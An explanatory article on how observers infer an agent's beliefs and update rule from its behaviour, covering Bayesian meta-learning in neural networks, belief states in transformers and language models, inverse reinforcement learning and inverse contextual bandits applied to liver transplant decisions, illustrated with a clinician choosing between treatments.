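Here π is the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred. The network never sees θ, so the sequences it has to predict follow a mixture over all the possible success rates:

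ξ(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) P(θ) dθ

The average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ξ and π. This measure of the mismatch between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. A network can therefore reach the lowest loss only by predicting as the mixture does:

ξ(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = ∫ P(yₙ | θ) P(θ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) dθ

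This is the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible success rates, weighted by their posterior probability.

With a uniform prior, 62.5% of the training sequences that begin with four recoveries and two failures continue with a recovery. A network that predicts 0.625 after such a start has an average loss of 0.662 on the next outcome. If it predicted 0.431, as the delta rule does when the failures come last, its average loss would be 0.737. Training pushes the network towards 0.625 just by reducing its average loss.

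### Where the argument stops

The argument describes the result of perfect training. A real network may be too small to represent the best predictions, or training may stop before it finds them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that optimal prediction requires memory, but notes that it is far from clear whether a given type of network can represent the optimal solution and whether training will find it.

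A network may also update incorrectly on tasks unlike those in its training. If every treatment in training had a fixed success rate, there is no reason to expect the network to handle a drifting rate correctly. Its prior also comes from the mix of tasks in training. Suppose most of the treatments worked well, with success rates that followed a beta distribution with counts of (6, 2). After four recoveries and two failures, the best estimate of the chance of another recovery is 10/14, or 0.714. An observer who assumed a uniform prior would expect 0.625 and might wrongly conclude that the network gave too little weight to failures.

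The result also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed this objective and produced agents that, unlike agents trained the standard way, were sensitive to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

Where the argument applies, a trained network should share a Bayesian's limitations. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tried to adapt them by adding a prefix to the input. A suitable prefix made a network predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads almost perfectly. But they found no prefix that properly prepared it for a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A Bayesian with a uniform prior has the same difficulty, because its posterior has a single peak after any series of flips. Changing the network's weights could overcome the problem.

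Language models learn from an enormous and largely unknown mix of text, so nobody can calculate the exact posterior that this argument implies for them. Researchers first tested the argument on small networks, for which they could calculate the exact posterior.

### Small networks with a known posterior

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two uncertain options, all with known Bayesian solutions. For the prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the Bayesian solution's over 20 steps. For the choice tasks, they compared rewards, since different actions can be equally good. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian solutions.

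Mikulik and colleagues also compared the network's memory with the Bayesian's (for coin flips, the counts of heads and tails). They trained a second network to convert the first network's memory into the Bayesian's, and a third to do the reverse. The first conversion generally recovered the Bayesian's memory and predictions, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept unnecessary details, such as the order of the flips. Training penalises only bad predictions, so a network can keep such details without penalty.

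In the choice tasks, the conversion into the Bayesian's memory often worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. A large network with random weights tends to reach a different state after each history, so a second network can learn to compute the counts from that state. Being able to decode a posterior from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network computes one.

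Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, examined networks trained only to predict future reward. The tasks came from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials had no drink, so the longer a mouse waited, the less likely a drink became. If no drink has come by the time half of them would have arrived, the probability has fallen from 90% to 82%.

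The exact posterior in these tasks covered 25 hidden states. Hennig and colleagues used linear regression to estimate it from the activity of networks with 50 units. The regression explained 61% and 67% of the variation in the posterior in the two versions of the task, up from 38% and 41% before training. Networks with only two units could also predict reward accurately, but their activity contained much less information about the posterior. Good reward predictions therefore did not require the full posterior, which is consistent with the earlier examples of sufficient memories.

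Some untrained networks also allowed good decoding if their random weights were set up suitably. Changes in activity over time distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. The posterior takes longer to settle back to its resting value after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network with 50 units showed this difference, while the untrained ones did not.

### Belief states in transformers

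Most language models are transformers, which process the whole text so far instead of carrying a single memory state from one step to the next. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. For every input, they calculated the exact posterior over the three states. Each posterior can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all inputs form a fractal. They then used linear regression to predict each posterior from 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

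The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the rest. Shuffling the posteriors among the inputs made the predictions collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the regression was not simply imposing the expected shape.

A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two histories can lead to different posteriors over the hidden states even though the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both. In a network trained to predict the next bit, the distances between internal representations closely followed the distances between the posteriors (R² = 0.95) and matched the differences in next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Information about the posteriors was spread across several layers, and the final layer alone did not contain all of it.

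These results show that the transformer keeps information it will need for later predictions as well as for the next one. A regression can't show how the transformer computes that information, or whether its predictions use it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at the computation itself. Bayes' rule normally works one observation at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, handles all the earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that it approximates the posterior by adding a separate correction for each symbol:

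P(S) + Σᵢ [P(S | zᵢ) − P(S)]

P(S) is the probability of a hidden state before any evidence, and P(S | zᵢ) is its probability given only the symbol zᵢ.

Adding the corrections from separate signals can produce large errors. Suppose a fixed hidden state has a prior probability of 50%, and each of two independent signals alone would raise it to 80%. Under Bayes' rule, each signal multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Adding the two 30-point corrections to the prior gives 110%, which is not a valid probability. In the trained transformer, the activity just after attention formed a different fractal from the true posteriors, and the correct one appeared only after a further layer had processed the result.

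Older symbols also had less weight. In one process, the weight fell by 45% with each step back, so a symbol five steps back had about 5% of the weight of the latest one. The hidden state kept changing, so this decline is not a recency bias.

### Earlier tests of language models

One way to test a language model without knowing its prior is to check whether its predictions change on average when it imagines more data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients that has reached its halfway point. If the order of patients doesn't matter, a Bayesian must give the same prediction for the next patient as for any later one:

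P(yₙ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₙ) = P(yₙ₊ₖ | y₁, …, yₙ)

Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. If an agent imagines the next few patients using its own predictions and then updates on them, its estimate should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new about the drug.

Three of the update rules from the previous section show what the test can detect. Each clinician below has seen four recoveries followed by two failures and imagines one more patient.

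| Update rule | Estimate now | After an imagined recovery | After an imagined failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.3 | 0.431 | 0.602 | 0.302 | 0.431 |
| Each failure counted twice | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.417 | 0.481 |

The clinician who counts failures twice becomes more pessimistic just by imagining another patient, so the test detects the negativity bias. The delta rule passes the test despite its recency bias. Detecting that bias requires presenting the same outcomes in a different order.

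Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The models' predictions stayed stable over short sequences that the models generated themselves, but in some settings they drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. More precisely, the models don't learn as a Bayesian would who assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Order matters in most text, so a model trained on text could reasonably start with a different assumption.

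Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave models sequences of flips from biased coins and compared their predictions with Bayesian ones. The models often started with a bias towards one side but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, so most of the error came from the prior. A long enough sequence of flips influenced the predictions more than a statement in the prompt about the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues also fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which older flips gradually lose weight, and found that the models discounted older flips this way. The two sets of findings are compatible, because small errors in each update can add up over a long imagined sequence.

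Like people in psychology experiments, language models can learn more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. Johannes Schubert and colleagues found this asymmetry in 2024 when they gave models choice tasks from psychology. It reversed for the option the models had not chosen, and disappeared when the prompt did not present the outcomes as results of the model's own choices. Small networks trained to earn reward in such tasks behaved similarly. Since that kind of training pushes towards Bayesian behaviour, the asymmetry may partly be a sensible response to the tasks rather than an error.

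Training can also target the update rule directly. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian program that recommended flights while learning a user's preferences. The models' updates became more Bayesian, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of recommendation. Training on the program's guesses, including its early mistakes, worked better than training on the correct answers.

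### Whether actions depend on the decoded belief

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) tested both beliefs and actions in three openly available language models. The models played games with hidden information, including a repeated two-choice game against an opponent with a fixed, hidden strategy. The researchers trained linear regressions to estimate the hidden facts from the models' internal activity, and also asked the models directly. The regressions' estimates were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons.

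The decoded beliefs became less Bayesian as the games went on. By round 10 of the repeated game, the correlation between changes in the decoded belief and the changes Bayes' rule required had fallen to less than half its initial value. In one model, the early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to decode from that model's activity than the moves in between.

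To test whether the beliefs affected actions, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' activity in the direction that the regression associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials of the repeated game, the models' choices moved towards those they made when that belief was true, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, one model did no better than chance. The decoded beliefs therefore influenced actions, but only weakly and unreliably.

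The models would also have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games if they had chosen the best response to the decoded belief. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models hold beliefs they don't use, because a regression on the written record of the game estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as one on the model's activity. The decoded belief may therefore be little more than a tally of the opponent's moves. The models also tended to favour particular action letters, which lowers earnings whatever a model believes. An observer who inferred beliefs from these models' choices alone could mistake that bias for a belief about the opponent.

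Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal but did not consistently raise their earnings. Agents that keep a written record of their beliefs may have the same problem, since an accurate belief can affect what an agent does without leading it to the best action.

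## Inferring beliefs with an update rule fixed in advance

Observers can rarely read the beliefs of people or animals from internal activity, as researchers try to do with trained networks, so they have to assume a rule for how those beliefs change. The older approach fixes this update rule before looking at the data, nearly always as Bayes' rule, and estimates only the other unknowns, such as the agent's prior, its goals or the noise in its choices. If the agent updates its beliefs in some other way, the mismatch will distort the estimates, and the observer may mistake a quirk of memory for a preference.

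### Bayesian agents with unknown goals and assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends it to POMDPs. The observer knows the rules of the environment and assumes that the agent also knows them, updates its belief exactly and follows an optimal policy. If the observer also has the agent's observations, it can calculate the agent's belief at every step and only needs to fit the reward function.

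Choi and Kim give the example of a spoken dialogue system, whose designers can count how often it mishears people but can't similarly measure how bad a failed conversation is compared with asking one more question. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward either, because a reward of zero for every outcome makes every policy optimal and so always fits. The earlier method that Choi and Kim adapted therefore looks for the reward under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by the widest total margin, and it favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

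Daunizeau and colleagues, who described the experimenter's task as an inference about an inference, left more open. They assume that a person updates by Bayes' rule under some model of the task, and they fit the person's prior and preferences. The best-known model in this tradition is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Christoph Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues published in 2011. It describes a person who tracks a drifting quantity and also estimates how fast it drifts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the person stores the log odds of success, μ, with a variance *s*. If *p* is the success probability that μ implies, and *v* is how much drift the person expects between outcomes, an outcome *y* changes them as follows:

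1/s′ = 1/(s + v) + p(1 − p)

μ′ = μ + s′(y − p)

Suppose the clinician's estimate is 0.80 and *s* is 0.5. If the clinician expects little drift (*v* = 0.05), one failure lowers the estimate to 0.73. With a lot of expected drift (*v* = 2), the same failure lowers it to 0.49. The observer assumes the model's structure and fits how much drift each person expects and how noisy their responses are. A clinician who reacts strongly to the last two failures would therefore appear to expect rapid change. That may be true, but the model has no separate parameter for someone who believes the success rate is fixed and still overweights recent patients.

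Inverse rational control also lets the agent be wrong about the world. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) assumes that an animal acts to get the most reward according to its own understanding of the task, and fits both that understanding and the reward by maximum likelihood. For example, an animal might think a feeding box refills every 15 seconds when it takes 30. It would keep coming back too early, and an observer who assumed it knew the true interval might conclude that walking takes it no effort. Pitkow, who worked on the method, describes the resulting beliefs as those that would be optimal under the animal's internal model. The animal's beliefs about the box change from moment to moment, but its understanding of how boxes refill stays fixed, so the method doesn't describe an agent still learning the rules.

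### Learning from rewards that nobody recorded

The agent in inverse contextual bandits learns the rules from evidence that the observer can't see. Hüyük and colleagues developed the method for liver transplant decisions. When a donor liver arrives, the agent chooses one patient from the waiting list. A vector *x* lists eight features of each possible pairing of organ and patient, including the patient's age and several blood test results. The agent assumes that the value of a transplant is a weighted sum of these features, and it learns the weights from the outcomes of past transplants.

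The Bayesian version of the method represents the agent's belief about the weights as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. After a transplant with features *x* and a reward *r*, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards, the belief becomes:

Σ′ = (Σ⁻¹ + x xᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

μ′ = Σ′(Σ⁻¹μ + r x/σ²)

Suppose there is a single feature, the agent starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ² is 1. A transplant with a feature value of 1 and a reward of 1 moves both the mean and the variance to 0.5. A second identical transplant moves them to 0.67 and 0.33. The updates get smaller as the agent gains experience, as they do for the clinician who keeps counts.

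The reward is hidden because it is the agent's own valuation of the result. A register can show how long a patient lived, but not how the doctors weighed those years against the needs of a sicker patient who had to wait. The formula for Σ′ doesn't contain *r*, so an observer who knew the starting covariance could calculate how sure the agent was at every point. But the formula for μ′ does contain *r*, so the observer has to infer what the agent believed from later choices. If doctors begin to favour patients with high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, then earlier transplants to such patients probably seemed to go well.

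The observer also needs an action rule. Hüyük and colleagues assume that the agent draws a set of weights from its belief before each decision, as in Thompson sampling, and then applies softmax to the values that those weights give the patients. Their algorithm alternates between sampling what the record lacks and improving its estimates:

1. Guess the true weights and the agent's initial belief, and pick provisional weights for every decision.
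2. Draw a full series of rewards that fits the provisional weights and the guesses. These rewards have a Gaussian distribution, so the algorithm can draw them exactly.
3. Apply the update rule to those rewards to get the agent's belief before each decision. Draw two candidate sets of weights from each belief, and keep one according to how probable each makes the choice that the agent actually made.
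4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, adjust the guesses from step 1 to make the sampled series more probable on average. Then start sampling again.

Suppose that in step 3 the first candidate gives the actual choice a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.4. The algorithm keeps the first candidate a quarter of the time and the second otherwise. The procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data with missing parts, and step 4 is the maximisation step. The procedure produces many possible histories of the agent's beliefs, and the spread among them reflects the observer's uncertainty. The observer has to set σ² and the inverse temperature of the softmax in advance.

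### Beliefs that drift smoothly

Hüyük and colleagues' other version drops Bayes' rule and the rewards altogether. It treats the mean of the agent's belief, βₜ, as a random walk:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + δₜ, where δₜ ~ N(0, Σ_B)

Small changes from one decision to the next are likely, and large ones are very unlikely. The algorithm samples a path for the beliefs, then samples the weights behind each choice, and repeats both steps. Because it fits the whole path at once, later choices help determine its estimates of earlier beliefs.

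This version can describe many kinds of learner, but it doesn't specify how evidence changes their beliefs. It can show that doctors came to care more about creatinine, but not which transplants changed their minds or what they would conclude from the next one. It can't be used to measure a recency or negativity bias, since both are patterns in how an agent responds to outcomes. The spread of the agent's belief is also fixed, so the model can't represent an agent that becomes more certain with experience.

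### A test with simulated doctors

Nobody knows what real doctors believed, so Hüyük and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents choosing among real organs and patients. They set the true weights by regressing the survival times of transplant patients on the eight features. The error in the table is the absolute difference between the agent's average belief and the estimate, summed over the eight weights. The "fixed belief" column shows a standard method that assumes the agent knew the true weights from the start.

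| Simulated agent | Bayesian version | Smooth-drift version | Fixed belief | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by Bayes' rule and samples from its posterior | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.206 | 0.395 |
| Learns everything in a single jump | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.238 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.238 |
| Learns, then partly regresses | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.238 |

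The Bayesian version did better on the agent that updated by Bayes' rule, whose learning it describes exactly. On the agent that learned in a single jump, it did hardly better than giving every feature the same weight. It can't easily reproduce such a jump because its updates shrink with experience. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that new guidelines might cause similar jumps in medical practice.

A method based on smooth drift copes with a jump because it can spread the jump over several decisions. In one dimension, a single step of ten standard deviations has a density e⁻⁵⁰ times that of no change, while ten steps of one standard deviation together have a relative density of e⁻⁵. The fitted belief therefore climbs steeply around the time of the jump instead of missing it.

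For the agent that regressed, the errors of the two versions are too close to tell which is better, given the variation between the five runs. The fixed-belief method did nearly as well on that agent, so modelling the changes gained little. Cutting the posterior-sampling agent's record into ten equal periods and fitting each separately gave an error of 0.407, worse than a uniform guess, because each period had too little data.

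### Liver allocation and the MELD score

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the smooth-drift version to the real transplant records. They measured each feature's importance by the size of its weight as a share of the total for all eight features. In 2000, creatinine and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) were the least important features. Both became much more important over the next decade, lost some of that importance towards the end of it, and steadily regained it from 2015.

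These changes match the history of the MELD score, a measure of how severe a patient's liver disease is. It came into use in 2002 and gives most weight to INR and creatinine. Over time, doctors increasingly used exceptions, which gave priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that the score doesn't capture. In 2015 a new rule capped the extra points that such patients could receive. The algorithm had no information about these events.

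Bilirubin, the third ingredient of the score, fits the pattern less well because its importance did not rise until 2008, six years after the score was introduced. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin has less weight in the score and may have mattered more once patients were generally sicker, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

The match is good evidence that the method can detect changes in practice. Whether it detected changes in belief is less clear, because a doctor can follow a new scoring system without being convinced by it. Hüyük and colleagues say that the method describes how an agent effectively behaves, not what it really intends. The "agent" here is also a whole transplant system, with different doctors in 2000 and 2015. Since the smooth-drift version has no rule for learning from outcomes, the findings can't show whether anyone updated by Bayes'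 rule.

### Early choices and late choices

Researchers have since disagreed about which part of a learner's record is most useful, mainly because they want to recover different things. An agent's early choices vary as it explores. Later it settles on what it thinks is best, and its choices become more accurate but less varied.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, want the agent's own beliefs, as Hüyük and colleagues did, and so rely on the period when it is still exploring. They study agents that choose option *a* with probability

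qₐ = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ)

Here μₐ is the agent's estimate for the option, σₐ is its uncertainty, and *v* is an S-shaped curve such as the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold κ makes the probabilities add up to one. An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards, and κ cancels out of the difference between two options:

μₐ − μ_b = σₐ v⁻¹(qₐ) − σ_b v⁻¹(q_b)

The observer never needs to know the rewards. As in the liver model, the agent's uncertainty, σ, depends only on its prior, the noise and its choices so far. The calculation uses Bayes' rule only for σ, so in principle it could recover the estimates of an agent that overreacts to failures, provided that the agent's uncertainty still shrank as Bayes' rule requires.

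The calculation becomes unreliable when the agent almost always makes the same choice. Suppose there are two treatments, *v* is the cumulative normal curve, and the agent's uncertainty about each treatment is 0.05. If the agent chooses the better-looking treatment 84% of the time, the inferred difference between its estimates is about 0.10, and an error of 0.9 percentage points in the 84% changes that difference by only 0.004. If the true probability is 99%, the same error could lead the observer to use 99.9% and infer a difference of 0.31 instead of 0.23. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent picks something other than its usual favourite and both options have a reasonable probability. The observer also has to estimate these probabilities, which is hard when each belief produces only one choice.

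Other researchers try to infer the true value of each option. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) also uses the exploration phase, because an agent that has finished learning rarely shows how bad the rejected options are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the observer knows only that the agent's average regret shrinks to zero, no method can guarantee more than finding the best action. If the agent instead keeps choosing by softmax while its estimates converge on the truth, its choice frequencies also reveal how much the options differ in value.

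Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, want a good policy for future cases, and exploratory choices are bad examples for that purpose. Their method therefore discards the early part of the record and fits a rule that imitates the rest. In simulations with 50 features, 200 options and up to 10,000 rounds, they discarded roughly the first N⁰·⁹ of *N* rounds, or about 4,000 out of 10,000. Keeping everything led to large errors, and so did discarding nearly everything. With the best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, the observer estimated the true weights about as accurately as the learner did, without seeing any rewards.

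The proof requires the agent to choose correctly more than half the time in every case after the cut-off. If its error rate is at most η, the upper limit on the observer's loss is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 when the agent is wrong 10% of the time and 5 when it is wrong 40% of the time. Kong and colleagues don't try to reconstruct how the learner evolved. For an observer who wants to know how the clinician's beliefs changed, the early choices that this method discards are the most useful part of the record. *IBCB* (2024) instead uses the whole history to estimate both the agent's final policy and the true reward weights.

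The method would also miss a bias that never goes away. A clinician who follows a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 keeps changing their mind however many patients they see. If the better treatment wins on average, imitating the clinician's late choices could still yield a good policy, but the observer would mistake the clinician for a settled expert with occasional lapses.

### Exact reasoning from a decaying record

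Zhu and colleagues take a middle course between assuming Bayes' rule and leaving the update rule open. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to a record of its past from which entries vanish. After each observation, this internal history *h* changes at random:

hₜ ~ f_θ(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

In this formula *o* is the new observation, *a* is the last action and θ is the forgetting rate. The agent has to recompute its belief from the surviving history instead of just updating its previous belief, because losing an old observation changes what it should have concluded from that observation onwards.

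Suppose that whenever a new outcome arrives, the clinician has a 30% chance of forgetting each older one, and doesn't notice the gaps. After four recoveries and then two failures, the clinician is more likely to remember each failure than each recovery. The clinician's estimate averages 0.44, close to the 0.431 that a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would give. But individual clinicians' estimates would vary widely. One who remembered only the two failures would estimate 0.25, and one who remembered everything would estimate 0.625.

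An observer therefore has to infer both the forgetting rate and what the agent remembers. There are soon too many possible memories to check, so Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which follows a limited sample of them. For each candidate forgetting rate, the filter keeps a set of candidate memories. At every step, it adds the new observation to each memory and removes entries at that rate. It then computes what an agent with that memory would believe and how likely that agent would be to take the action the real agent took. The filter gives more weight to memories that make this action likely, and to the forgetting rates they belong to.

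If two rates start with equal weight, and the agent's action has an average probability of 0.1 under the first rate's memories and 0.4 under the second's, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. The filter needs the best policy for an agent with each rate, so Zhu and colleagues trained eleven policies in advance, for rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

They tested the filter in the T-maze from the first section, where an agent sees an object and must later turn towards its match. With a forgetting rate of 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4 it stays to look several times, and at 0.7 it sometimes walks back to check. At 1 it doesn't look and turns at random. Walking back is a strong sign that the agent has forgotten the object, so the observer can learn something from its actions about its present memory as well as its forgetting rate.

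The small final error mentioned in the first section, 0.0087, is the error in the forgetting rate. Zhu and colleagues don't report an error for the belief. As the clinician example shows, an observer could know the rate exactly and still be unsure what the agent believed. The true rate was also always one of the eleven values the observer started with, which makes a very small error easier to achieve.

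In another simulation, an AI assistant used the inferred rate and memory to decide how to help. It mostly left alone the agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go.

The most important assumption is that the observer knows the form of forgetting. If the clinician remembers failures better than recoveries, no single forgetting rate describes their memory, and the filter would converge on the rate that fit best. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The observer also assumes that the agent has adapted perfectly to its own forgetfulness. A person who forgets a lot but thinks their memory is good wouldn't walk back to check, and could look less forgetful than they are.

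### A clinician misread as a Bayesian

After four recoveries and then two failures, the clinician who learns by the delta rule estimates the new treatment's success rate at 0.431. The clinician therefore gives the next five patients the old treatment, which works 55% of the time, and the estimate stays at 0.431.

An observer who assumes Bayes' rule and a uniform prior thinks the clinician's estimate is 0.625. At that estimate, with the inverse temperature at 20 as before, the probability of five refusals in a row is about 1 in 5,000. At the clinician's real estimate, it is 64%. But because the observer has fixed the update rule, they can't consider that the clinician's estimate might differ from 0.625, and have to change something else in the model to explain the refusals.

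The observer could assume that the clinician's choices are noisy and lower the inverse temperature. But even at zero, where choices are completely random, five refusals have a probability of only 3%. The observer could instead add a dislike of the new treatment. A dislike equivalent to subtracting 0.194 from the success rate fits the choices perfectly, because it is exactly the gap between 0.625 and 0.431. The observer would then conclude that the clinician is well informed but strongly averse to a treatment they know is better.

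This mistake leads to bad predictions. Suppose the clinician now watches a colleague's next two patients recover on the new treatment. The clinician's estimate rises to 0.721, and they would choose the new treatment 97% of the time. The observer raises the assumed estimate only to 0.70, subtracts the supposed dislike, and predicts that the clinician will choose the new treatment 29% of the time.

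If the two failures had come before the four recoveries, the clinician's estimate would have been 0.819, while the observer's figure would still have been 0.625. The observer would then have inferred a preference for the new treatment, also worth 0.194. An observer who saw the clinician respond to both orders would have good reason to doubt that either preference was real, and to learn the update rule from the data instead of fixing it in advance, for example by fitting a neural network.

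## Inferring beliefs with a learned memory state

An observer who learns the update rule from data no longer has to attribute the clinician's refusals to noise or dislike. Chan and colleagues do this with a model they call inverse online learning. "Online learning" in machine learning means learning from cases one at a time, and the inverse problem is to infer from a record how an agent has been learning. The model estimates the perceived treatment effect in every case, and the rule by which it changes, from the features xₜ, the actions aₜ (1 for treating, 0 for not treating) and the outcomes yₜ.

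### Three assumptions

Chan and colleagues' first assumption, mutual observability, is that the recorded features include everything the agent knew about the case when it acted, and nothing more. If a surgeon refuses livers that look fatty and the record doesn't mention their appearance, several such refusals in a row could look like a loss of confidence in transplants.

The second assumption, perceived optimality, is that the agent picks the action it thinks will lead to the better outcome. If its choices are partly random, the probability of treating must still rise with the perceived effect of treatment. Chan and colleagues argue that a clinician who violated this must be acting with malicious intent, which seems too strong. A clinician might turn down a liver that would prolong a patient's life because the patient is afraid of surgery, and the model would then treat the patient's fear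 as a belief about survival.

The third assumption, continual adaptation, allows the agent's policy to change with experience but doesn't require it to, so an agent that never learns also satisfies it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can rarely check the other two assumptions.

### From memory to action

The memory mₜ is a list of numbers. A neural network *f* takes the previous memory and the previous case and produces a mean and a covariance, and the model draws the new memory from a Gaussian with those values:

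(μₜ, Σₜ) = f(mₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

mₜ ~ N(μₜ, Σₜ)

This network never receives the current patient's features, so the memory can't contain an answer tailored to that patient and has to encode a general belief about which patients benefit.

A second network, *g*, converts the memory into a weight for each feature. The perceived treatment effect τ is the weighted sum of the present patient's features:

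wₜ = g(mₜ)

τₜ = wₜ · xₜ

In the full model, the agent uses one set of weights to predict the outcome with treatment and another to predict the outcome without it. The perceived effect, τ, is the difference between the two predictions. Choices depend only on τ, so Chan and colleagues set the second set of weights to zero. Because only τ matters, some changes of belief are indistinguishable at the moment of choice. If the clinician's estimate for the new treatment rises from 0.625 to 0.725, or the estimate for the old one falls from 0.55 to 0.45, τ rises from 0.075 to 0.175 either way.

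Finally, a logistic rule turns the perceived effect into a probability of treating:

P(aₜ = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(τₜ − τ₀)))

The observer fits the inverse temperature β and the effect τ₀ at which the agent is equally likely to treat or not.

Suppose the features are a constant 1 and a severity score from 0 to 1, with weights of −0.10 and 0.35. With β at 20 and τ₀ at zero, the clinician treats a mild case (severity 0.2) 35% of the time and a severe one (severity 0.8) 97% of the time. If a bad result then lowers the weight on severity to 0.15, these probabilities drop to 20% and 60%. That one experience makes the clinician less likely to treat any later patient, especially a severe case.

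Chan and colleagues defend the linear form by arguing that doctors are unlikely to think in higher-order terms and that clinical guidelines often use linear cut-offs. The weights can change with every case, so the model can still represent complicated changes over time. But if a doctor consistently believes that a treatment helps only middle-aged patients, no linear weight on age can express that belief. The fitted weights might shift as the ages of recent patients change, even though the doctor's belief stays the same.

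### The observer's Gaussian

The Gaussian over memory is part of the observer's model and describes how predictable the agent's memory is. It is not the agent's posterior. If a clinician with counts of (5, 3) always counts correctly, the best value for Σ is zero, although the clinician is still unsure of the success rate. Σ would be large for a clinician who is certain of each opinion but changes it erratically.

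The treatment rule doesn't use the agent's uncertainty either, so clinicians with counts of (5, 3) and (50, 30) differ only in how much the next outcome changes their beliefs. An observer who sees this difference still can't conclude that the agent stores a probability distribution, because an agent that learned more slowly with experience would behave the same way.

### Training with hindsight

To fit the networks, the observer looks for settings that make the recorded actions probable. That probability is an average over every possible sequence of memories, and no formula gives it. Chan and colleagues therefore use a method from Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2016), in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*, which trains an additional network to guess the hidden states from the record. With *q* for the guess of this inference network and *p* for the prediction of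 the memory network, training maximises

Σₜ E[log P(aₜ | xₜ, mₜ)] − Σₜ E[KL(q(mₜ) ‖ p(mₜ))]

The first sum rewards guesses that make the agent's actions likely. The second penalises guesses that differ from the memory network's predictions, using the KL divergence, the measure of mismatch from the section on trained networks. The observer wants to maximise the log probability of the actions. The total never exceeds this log probability, so raising the total raises a lower limit on it. In each round of training, the program draws a series of memories from *q*, computes the total, and adjusts all the networks slightly to increase it.

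Suppose the memory is a single number, the perceived effect. After four recoveries and two failures, the memory network predicts 0.075, the same value a Bayesian would reach, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The clinician then refuses the new treatment. If the inference network moved its guess to −0.025, the log probability of that refusal would rise by about 1.2, but the penalty would be 2, so a single refusal doesn't justify moving that far. If the clinician refused three times in a row and the perceived effect stayed the same in between, the gain would be about 3.6, which is enough to justify the move.

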